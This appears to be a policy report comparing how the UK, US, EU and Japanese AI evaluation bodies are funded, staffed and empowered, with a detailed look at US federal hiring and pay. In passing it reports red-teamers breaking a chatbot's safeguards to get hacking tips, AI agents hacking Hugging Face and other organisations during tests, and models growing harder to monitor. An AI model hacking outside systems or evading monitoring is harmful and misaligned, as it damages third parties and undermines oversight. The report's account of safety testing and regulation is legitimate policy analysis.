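The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the normal civil-service requirements. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, for example, is American. But recruits from abroad may struggle to get security clearance, because the two more common levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, though a researcher who arrives from abroad may spend much of a 24-month stay unable to read the intelligence that would make a test more realistic.

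People lent by other organisations can fill part of that gap. The institute takes secondees and consultants as well as employees, though its careers page does not give numbers. In 2024 it agreed with Canada's institute to create routes for secondments in both directions. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he has since returned there. Whether or not he was formally a secondee, he brought knowledge of a secret agency that the institute could hardly have found by hiring on the open market.

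The AI Security Institute has lost senior people despite good pay and flexible hiring. By 23 November 2026, its careers page listed Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist, although he had held the post in June. The page also listed no open technical research posts.

### Influence without powers

Developers benefit from giving the institute access to their models. In spring 2026, Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. OpenAI received this expensive work free, from people who can also consult the security agencies. That gives developers a commercial reason to submit their next model, and the testers learn more from each new one.

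That exchange gives the institute early access to models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published its findings six days later. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had seen both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Parallel Parliament. But the testers do not learn how developers train their models.

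Developers' 2026 system cards give some outside confirmation, since Transformer found that these safety documents credit the British institute but not the US center. The cards are good evidence that the British testers find real flaws, but weaker evidence that the Americans do not, because developers choose whom to credit and an American finding that touches on classified work would be unlikely to appear in a public document.

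Inside government, the institute's main technical partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and advises the country on cyber defence. In October 2026 Narayan asked the two bodies and the digital ministry to develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The institute cannot order the NCSC to lend it staff, but it does not seem to have needed to, perhaps because it has models and engineers that the NCSC wants to use, and because a minister who attends Cabinet has asked for the work.

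Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in August 2025. She reported directly to him and the technology secretary and split her week between Downing Street and the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A finding could therefore reach the prime minister without passing through several layers of officials who might drop it. However, the arrangement depends on one person and on a prime minister who wants her advice.

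At the turn of December 2026, the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI, particularly from systems that might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. He told a committee of MPs about the danger, asked the institute to publish its letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

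The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times' description of AI as having seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. It also quotes the writer Tom Ough, who thinks it took both the letter and a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions to change the prime minister's mind. The attack may have mattered more. Even so, the prime minister cited the institute's advice by name when explaining why he acted, although the institute has no external powers. The US center has no comparable public example from 2026.

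### Six times, eight times or ten times the budget

Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree, mostly because they use different American figures. The Associated Press story on ABC News compares the British budget with the US center's annual allocation of $10 million. Transformer uses about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computing projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the American budget at roughly a tenth of the British one. At the exchange rate that The New York Times used in May 2026, £66 million is about $88 million, which gives the following results.

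| Account | American base | Published ratio | Ratio to $88 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million | About 8 | 8.8 |
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | 5.9 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Not stated | Roughly 10 | – |

Six is the better figure for comparing what each body can spend this year, but the ratio is nearer nine for the funding each can count on, because the loan runs out after two years. None of the ratios includes the £120 million of October 2026 or the value of the British computing programme.

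The British institute has a little over three times as many staff as its American counterpart, by Transformer's count, which is a smaller gap than the one in funding. It therefore has nearly twice as much money per person, which pays for grants, machines and support that the American testers have to get elsewhere.

Comparing the two bodies can't show that funding produced the influence, because they differ in too many other ways. Sunak's backing came first and brought the £100 million, which paid for the researchers. Their work earned the reputation that later governments paid to keep. This sequence is consistent with either funding or political support being the decisive factor.

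A British prime minister with a majority can, within months, create a unit, fund it and tell departments to help it, whereas the US center depends on Congress for money and on the White House for attention. Transformer doubts that the British design would work in the US.

The two bodies have also advised on different decisions. American officials had to decide whether to block products worth billions of dollars to American companies, with those companies' allies present. British ministers have mostly had to decide whether to take a warning seriously, and it is easier for a body to be influential when the government has less to lose by acting on its advice.

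Political support for the UK institute has continued since Sunak, who first gave it, lost office in 2024. Starmer had also left office by July 2026. The institute kept its funding under the successors of both and gained more, although it had no statute and no power over other agencies. It also kept some of the same people. Henry de Zoete, its director since August 2026, helped to set it up as an adviser in Sunak's time. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) also records that he had been digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, so he was not an obvious choice for a Labour government.

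### What ministers, the Treasury and Washington can take away

That support has come with changes that the institute did not control and that needed no vote in Parliament. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it and gave it a team on criminal misuse. He insisted that its work would not change, but his department confirmed that it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had founded it to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, objected that it was unclear who would now deal with those harms.

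The move to the centre of government was just as abrupt. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the minister replied mainly that AI now had a voice in Cabinet. Four months later the institute was briefing the prime minister, so the worst fears about lost momentum look exaggerated, although the next prime minister could move it again.

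The institute's funding is also time-limited. A spending review sets budgets for a few years at most, and in each one the institute competes with hospitals and schools for money. It advertises "long-term resourcing commitments", but a later Chancellor can cut any commitment that is not in law and most that are.

The institute's most serious weakness is that it depends on American companies for access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the institute confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Politico, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the American government had examined them.

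The apparent block was only partial. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It is not public whether Mythos 5.1 was among the others. When asked how long the access would last, he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

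The institute had the staff, the money and the developers' goodwill, but a foreign government could apparently still interrupt its work with a request. More internal powers would not have helped, nor would a say over the NCSC's budget. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the White House opposed the testing, a developer might delay selling the model there or not sell it there at all.

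Parliament has had trouble getting access to the institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute's staff and got no confirmation until September, when it was offered a date during a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay coincided with a new director and a new department, which may explain it. But the institute also keeps much of its research private and, because it has no statutory basis, has no legal duty to report to MPs.

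### Proposals for a statute

Starmer's government planned a bill on AI. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, it would have made developers' voluntary commitments binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which is more independent of ministers than a directorate. The bill never appeared, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on it under Burnham by September 2026.

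Two narrower proposals have followed. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but such bills rarely pass and his lacks government support. Narayan has proposed changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that might require reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complains in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan's plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Neither proposal, as described so far, would give the institute a legal right to test a model.

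The fullest proposal comes from the same Commons committee that had struggled to get a meeting. In November 2026 it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and forbid a release. The institute would still supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

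Keeping the institute separate from the regulator helps because a developer may be less open with testers who can also punish it. But the institute would then depend on the regulator to use its findings, much as it now depends on the prime minister. Burnham had not adopted the plan when he spoke to MPs a few weeks later. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, so testing remains voluntary for now.

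## How do the EU and Japan organise evaluation across governments and ministries?

EU law lets the European Union's AI Office demand information from developers and access to their models, a power that the British and American testing bodies lack. But the Office has less freedom than UK AISI over hiring and pay. Japan's AI Safety Institute is weaker on both counts. It brings ministries together and publishes guidance, but it cannot compel ministries or developers to do anything.

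### The AI Office inside the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024 inside an existing department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office under DG CONNECT's annual management plan. According to a footnote, the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules. European Offices, such as the one that recruits EU staff, have their money set out separately in the budget, but the AI Office has to get its share within DG CONNECT.

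The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and gives it sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In practice the Office investigates and drafts, and the Commission decides. The Commission would therefore decide whether to impose a large fine on an American developer, and its members also have to consider trade with the United States.

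The Office coordinates as well as regulates. National authorities enforce the rules on most other AI systems, and the Office runs the secretariat of the AI Board, where the member states sit. It does not appoint or pay the national officials. It must also work with other Commission departments, including the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on model testing, but the 2024 decision gives it no right to borrow their staff.

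### Slow appointments and fixed pay scales

The Commission appoints the Office's leaders and has tended to choose its own officials. Lucilla Sioli, the first head, had worked for the EU since 1997 and already directed its AI policy, according to Euronews (2024). Two of the most technical posts, head of AI safety and chief scientific adviser, took much longer to fill. Both were vacant when the Office opened in mid-2024, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that no announcement was expected before the summer.

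The safety unit waited about eighteen months for a head. Matthieu Delescluse got the job in December 2025 (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*), and Sioli ran the unit herself until then. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience, but at the Commission he had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He had no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on reporting by Politico. But an insider knows how to get a decision through the Commission, which is useful for a unit that can't take the decisions itself.

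The Office took about two years to fill the post of lead scientific adviser. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the adviser at the start of enforcement in August 2026. By then, the Office had written much of its guidance for developers without anyone in the post.

Below the leadership, the Office hires people in several ways, each with a drawback. Permanent officials usually enter through EU-wide competitions, which are slow, and their pay depends on grade and seniority. The Commission can hire contract agents faster, but generally for no more than six years. National experts on secondment get an allowance from the Commission, usually for up to four years. An expert from a national cyber agency can bring knowledge the Commission lacks, but will return to that agency afterwards and may not want to annoy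 it.

The EU AI Office can't simply pay more for rare skills, as UK AISI does with its technical allowance. Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. At least two employees had left for UK AISI by the second half of 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Even two departures would be noticeable in a safety unit of this size.

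In 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The Office seems to have reached that number two years later. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gave "more than 125" in spring 2026, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, then told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that she put the safety unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

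Other counts of the safety unit are a little lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36, tportal gives 37 and Dagens PS about 35. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the Office as expanding by "an additional 38 people" when enforcement began. That is so close to the size of the existing unit that these may be the same people, rather than new staff who would have enlarged the Office by a quarter. UK AISI, which has no enforcement role, has more than twice as many technical staff.

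Outside estimates of the staff the Office needs are much higher. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet told Dagens PS that supervising the most powerful models would probably take over 150 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain also campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it is not neutral, but its estimate is close to Touzet's.

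### Money from another programme

DG CONNECT has to fill the Office's permanent posts from its own staff, so each official who joins leaves another team or gives up other work. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, pays for contract staff and operations. It runs only until 2027, and the Office's funding after that depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

Transformer gives the Office's budget as €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. That is less than half of UK AISI's initial funding. The comparison is rough, since the two sums may cover different periods and the Office has tasks that UK AISI doesn't, such as promoting AI in industry.

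In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act that require the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources. The summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions no sum, so the Commission largely decides what is adequate. The changes also made the Office the sole supervisor of more AI systems, including those a company builds on a model from another firm in its group, and allowed it to carry out inspections. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates these responsibilities to 2 August 2026, when enforcement against model developers also began.

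In an earlier draft from November 2025, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission proposed charging companies fees when it checked certain high-risk AI systems before sale. The fees would not have applied to tests of frontier models, so they would not have solved the safety unit's problem.

### Experts from outside

The Office can partly make up for its small staff with outside experts. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advises it and can alert it to a dangerous model. An alert can lead the Office to open an evaluation, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the panellists have other jobs.

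The Commission can also pay contractors to test AI models. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for risks such as chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and cyber attack. Contracts let the AI Office use specialists, in biosecurity for example, who would not accept a Commission salary.

The Commission says it is building its own secure environments for testing the most sensitive models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German site Heise. Without a secure computer to run the models on, the Commission could make little use of its legal right to demand access to them. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about the environments in September 2026, a month after it gained that right.

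### Four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain their models for evaluation and require them to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to any developer with turnover above €500 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

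The AI Office began by sending companies letters requesting information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies can be fined for misleading answers.

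The July incidents made the first set more urgent. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission at first declined to say who had received its requests, but by October OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly known to be among the recipients (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* has Virkkunen's comments).

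On 6 November the Office sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

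By early December the Commission had not announced any fines, compulsory evaluations or orders to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission was still analysing the first replies in November. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

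One obstacle is legal, and more staff would not remove it. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that the legal status of the Hugging Face attack was unclear because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

The other obstacle may be political. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Despite this risk, the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, but it had more experience with that law and knew what it wanted Google to change.

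The Office has so few people that it also has to choose which risks to ignore. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in the same Swedish report against putting all the enforcement staff on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make the headlines. A larger unit could also look into manipulation and fundamental rights at the same time.

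### Japan's council of ministries

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry. About ten ministries and agencies, including those responsible for defence, police and digital government, take part through a council, along with public research institutes. A secretariat at IPA does the daily work. The first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan.

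IPA serves as the institute's legal employer and provides its offices and administration. Much of IPA's money comes through the economy ministry, and ministries and companies lend the institute staff. This arrangement made the institute quick to set up, because it required no new law or agency. But a ministry can take back its secondee, and the institute has no separate budget to hire a replacement.

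Japan's AI Safety Institute can't require a ministry to lend an expert, share data or adopt a test. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gave the stronger coordinating role to an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, which can ask ministries for documents and cooperation. If a ministry is unhelpful, the institute can try to have the headquarters make the request. The act contains no fines for developers, so Japan has no equivalent of the EU's right to demand access to a model.

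The institute's early output fits these limits. In 2024 it published one guide to what developers should check when they evaluate an AI system and another to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also worked with the United States to compare Japan's AI guidelines with NIST's risk framework, which is useful to Japanese companies that sell in both countries. But a ministry can agree to a guide without giving up staff or money, so the guides are weak evidence that the council could get scarce experts onto an urgent test. The government's first AI plan, adopted in December 2025, promised to strengthen the institute.

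### A network without staff or budget

The international network of AI safety institutes coordinates even more loosely. Governments agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It has no common staff or budget. Each member decides what to contribute and pays for it.

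In a joint test led by Singapore, institutes including those of Japan, the EU and the UK examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They gave two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked them.

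The participants found that both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader varied by language and type of harm. A test that only English speakers designed and checked would have missed both problems. The task suited the network well because each member had native speakers whom the others lacked, and nobody had to give up anything valuable to take part.

The models were also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the institutes did not need the developers' permission. An unreleased model with dangerous cyber abilities would be much harder to share. Membership of the network did not entitle the British testers to the models that the White House reportedly wanted kept from them.

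### What legal power can replace

Legal power can give evaluators access that would otherwise depend on developers' goodwill, within limits. Before August 2026, European officials depended on offers such as Anthropic's offer of Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Office can now demand access to models that developers sell in Europe, but a developer can still keep a model off the European market. The Commission would not discuss particular models or their availability in Europe, so it isn't known whether it had tried to get Mythos 5.1, which the British testers did not have.

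The law can also reduce the number of staff the EU needs, because the EU can make developers do work that the British institute does itself. According to Virkkunen, developers of very capable models must use external experts to test them. The developers pay for this testing, and the testers don't have to be hired on Commission pay grades. This is a large advantage for an office with about 40 safety staff.

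But judging whether those tests were any good takes skilled people, and a legal power is a poor substitute for them. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the Office can more easily punish a developer that refuses to answer than one that sends a confident report on a badly designed test.

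The EU's legal power only partly makes up for its weak control over staff and funds. The EU arrangement is stronger than the British one when a developer refuses to cooperate, and probably weaker when the developer cooperates but the flaw is hard to find. By early December 2026, the AI Office had not publicly used its own testers on a model whose developer objected, which would have provided better evidence.

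## How can a government body hire and pay AI experts?

American agencies are freer than the EU AI Office to hire specialists quickly and pay them well. The US center can hire an AI researcher without ranking every applicant, and the government's personnel chief can now approve a salary above $253,100 without asking the president. But the center holds few of these powers. It usually needs agreement from the Commerce Department or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets government-wide hiring rules.

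### The ordinary route

Most US federal civilian jobs belong to the "competitive service", which is open to all eligible applicants. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the usual hiring process. The agency analyses the job and posts it on a central website. Personnel staff check eligibility, which usually requires US citizenship, and rank the qualified applicants. A manager interviews people from the top group and makes an offer. Pay depends on the job's grade on the 15-grade General Schedule, plus a supplement for the local labour market.

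For years, agencies ranked applicants mainly by how they rated themselves. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 90% of open job announcements relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and a résumé check. Someone who had never tested a language model could claim to be an expert, and few personnel officers could have spotted the false claim. Since May 2025, agencies have had to include a technical or similar test. The same reform added four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would advance the president's policies. That question could deter researchers who want to report a model's dangers regardless of the president's views.

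The average US federal hire took 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* sets a target of 80. The Federation of American Scientists splits the 101 days into 55 before the candidate accepts and 46 between acceptance and the first day. A faster competition can therefore shorten only the first 55 days, about half of the wait.

The manager also needs permission to fill the job. President Trump froze most civilian hiring in January 2025, with exceptions for national security, and in February ordered a plan for agencies to hire one person for every four who left. Since October 2025, each agency has had to set up a committee that approves every vacancy. If Commerce's committee refuses a post, the center cannot fill it, even if the post is exempt from the competition.

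*January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, by OPM director Scott Kupor (2025), sets out the pay limits for 2026. General Schedule pay, including the local supplement, can't exceed $197,200. NIST's own system of broad pay bands gives it more choice over starting salaries but doesn't let it pay ordinary staff more than that.

### Exemptions from the ordinary route

The table gives the main special hiring authorities and other exceptions, with 2026 pay limits.

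| Route | Who must approve | How many posts | Pay limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | OPM, which has already approved certain AI jobs government-wide | No fixed number | Ordinary scale | None of its own |
| Excepted service (Schedule A) | OPM for a new category, the agency for an existing one | Depends on the category | Usually the ordinary scale | Depends on the category |
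| Senior scientific post | OPM, which allots posts to agencies | The agency's allotment | $228,000, or $209,600 without a certified appraisal system | None |
| Highly qualified expert | The defense secretary | 2,500, in the Defense Department only | Near the senior scientific limit, plus bonuses | Five years, plus one |
| Critical pay | OPM, after consulting the White House budget office | 800 across the government | $253,100, or more with the OPM director's written approval | Annual review |
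| Term appointment | The agency | No fixed number | Ordinary scale | Normally four years |
| Secondee from a university or non-profit | The agency and the lender | No fixed number | The home salary, with the cost shared by agreement | Two years, plus two |

Direct hire lets an agency make an offer without ranking applicants or giving veterans priority, but it doesn't raise salaries. The agency still advertises the job and checks that the applicant is qualified. *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (Hinton, 2025) confirms that agencies can use direct hire for certain AI jobs. Homeland Security planned to hire 50 AI experts this way in 2024, as Alder reported for FedScoop.

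Schedule A covers jobs for which ordinary examinations are impractical, including some fellowships. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that studied how to mobilise AI experts in a crisis, sees one advantage in it over hiring consultants, who are legally barred from doing work that regular employees already do. But the institute found that even expedited routes routinely take three to six months, which is no faster than the average for ordinary jobs. The comparison isn't exact, since AI security jobs may involve more checks than most.

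Senior scientific posts are permanent and suit researchers who don't want to manage people. The highly qualified expert route is faster and more flexible, but only the Defense Department can use it. The NSA is part of that department, so it can recruit more easily than the center for cyber tests that both might want to run. H.R. 9363, a House bill on the center, includes a clause for hiring 15 experts.

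Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that he wanted evaluators to serve "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026)). Term appointments fit that model. An expert can come for two years and leave without abandoning a permanent career, but the center then has to replace her just as she has learned how its tests work.

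The center most wants people who work at for-profit companies, but the Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't let those companies lend staff to the government. It does let a university lend a professor and share the cost of her salary. Tech Force offers another route through two-year placements, and its partners include OpenAI and Meta, according to The Daily Record's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring* (2026). A participant can take leave from a partner company to become a full-time federal employee, and she keeps any deferred pay the company owes her.

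### The memo on $400,000 salaries

Congress created critical pay in 1990 for posts that need extremely rare expertise, but agencies have barely used it. The law allows 800 such posts. OPM's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026) reports that OPM authorised 65 in 2025 and that agencies used the authority for only 25 people.

President Trump then used critical position pay authority on a much larger scale. The memorandum he signed on 29 May 2026, the White House's *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce*, allows up to 400 posts, paid up to $400,000 a year, on investment programmes related to national security. It covers investors, engineers and lawyers. Reports of 400 critical-minerals experts on $400,000 a year are nearly right, but both figures are maximums and the memorandum also extends to advanced materials and other supply chains. Bloomberg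 Government's *White House to Woo Wall Street Dealmakers With $400,000 Jobs* (2026) describes the recruits as dealmakers.

A president can therefore double the ordinary pay ceiling for a chosen group without a vote in Congress, because the 1990 law already allows it. No earlier administration had sought and obtained approval above the standard limit, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026). The president could not raise the legal maximum of 800 posts. If agencies fill all 400 and keep the 65 from 2025, 335 remain for the rest of the government. The memo also provided no money. OPM expects the salaries above $253,100 to cost an extra $44 million to $59 million a year, assuming agencies fill at least 300 posts, and agencies have to pay this from their existing budgets.

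The rules loosened further in August. The OPM director can now approve salaries above $253,100 himself, and agencies no longer have to show "rare" or "exceptional" circumstances. *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026) tells agencies to make full use of the power and says any field of expertise can qualify.

A senior evaluator at the center could therefore earn $400,000 without a new law. The Commerce Department would have to apply, because the authority belongs to agency heads and the center is part of a larger agency. For a salary that high, Commerce would need to describe a particular candidate, supply market data and show that it had trouble recruiting at lower rates. It would also have to fund the salaries. Ten evaluators at $400,000 would cost $4 million before benefits, or 40% of the center's $10 million appropriation.

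There is no public evidence that Commerce has asked for the approval. Kupor, who would sign it, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so the center's problem here may be more about priorities than law.

Critical pay has a weakness for an evaluator because the agency reviews it every year and can withdraw it. An employee who received advance notice of this has no right to appeal under the personnel rules. A tester whose findings embarrass the department could have her salary cut from $400,000 to $197,200. Other laws, such as those protecting whistleblowers, would still apply, but she would have to prove that the cut was a punishment.

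### An evaluator with two offers

A senior evaluator who joins the center at the General Schedule ceiling may earn far less than they would at a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* puts senior researchers' total pay at five times the federal ceiling or more, and says that new PhDs often get twice the ceiling. Five times the 2026 ceiling is $986,000 a year. This comparison uses a rough multiple instead of a real contract because developers rarely publish what they offer in shares.

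| Government offer | Annual pay | Shortfall against $986,000 | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Schedule ceiling | $197,200 | $788,800 | – |
| Senior scientific maximum | $228,000 | $758,000 | 4% |
| Ceiling plus a 25% recruitment bonus | $246,500 | $739,500 | 6% |
| Critical pay, standard maximum | $253,100 | $732,900 | 7% |
| Critical pay at the memo's maximum | $400,000 | $586,000 | 26% |

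The bonus is the most that agencies can normally offer, according to Government Executive (2025). Adding it to critical pay would not help much in the same year, because the government also limits total pay and defers much of the excess.

Over a two-year tour, the evaluator would give up about $1.6 million at the ordinary ceiling and $1.2 million at the memo's rate of $400,000. A new PhD with an industry offer of twice the ceiling, or $394,400, would lose no pay at the memo's rate. But the law reserves critical pay for exceptionally well-qualified people, so the candidates whose industry offers it could match are mostly those least likely to receive it.

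Some of the developer's offer is in shares, which an economist might discount because they may be hard to sell and could become worthless. But the shares could also make a researcher rich, as Anthropic's rise in value since 2023 shows, and one who has watched colleagues become millionaires probably won't discount them.

For a candidate who works for an AI developer, shares in the company may be a bigger problem than the government salary. Federal criminal law forbids officials to work on matters that directly and predictably affect their own finances, so she would have to sell the shares, obtain a waiver or stay out of the work. If she has to sell, a government certificate can let her postpone the capital-gains tax when she moves the money into approved investments. She would normally lose any unvested shares when she resigned from the developer. Staying out of the work is awkward in a small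 testing unit. An evaluator with OpenAI shares couldn't test OpenAI's models and might also have to avoid its competitors' models, since a finding that delayed Anthropic could help OpenAI.

The $400,000 dealmakers avoid this cost. They can keep their stock options, and OPM plans to let them take leave from their employers, as Tech Force participants do. That may be tolerable when a banker with options in a bank negotiates over a mine, but it would be much harder to defend if an evaluator held options in the company whose model she was testing and planned to go back to work there.

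An evaluator also faces limits after leaving government. The law on former officials treats anyone with basic pay of at least $197,220 as senior and, for a year after they leave, bars them from lobbying their old department for a new employer. General Schedule staff earn less than that, but an evaluator on critical pay would normally earn more. A separate rule permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific matter they handled themselves. Neither rule stops an evaluator from taking a research job at a developer, but she must withdraw from that company's evaluations once she begins to negotiate for the job.

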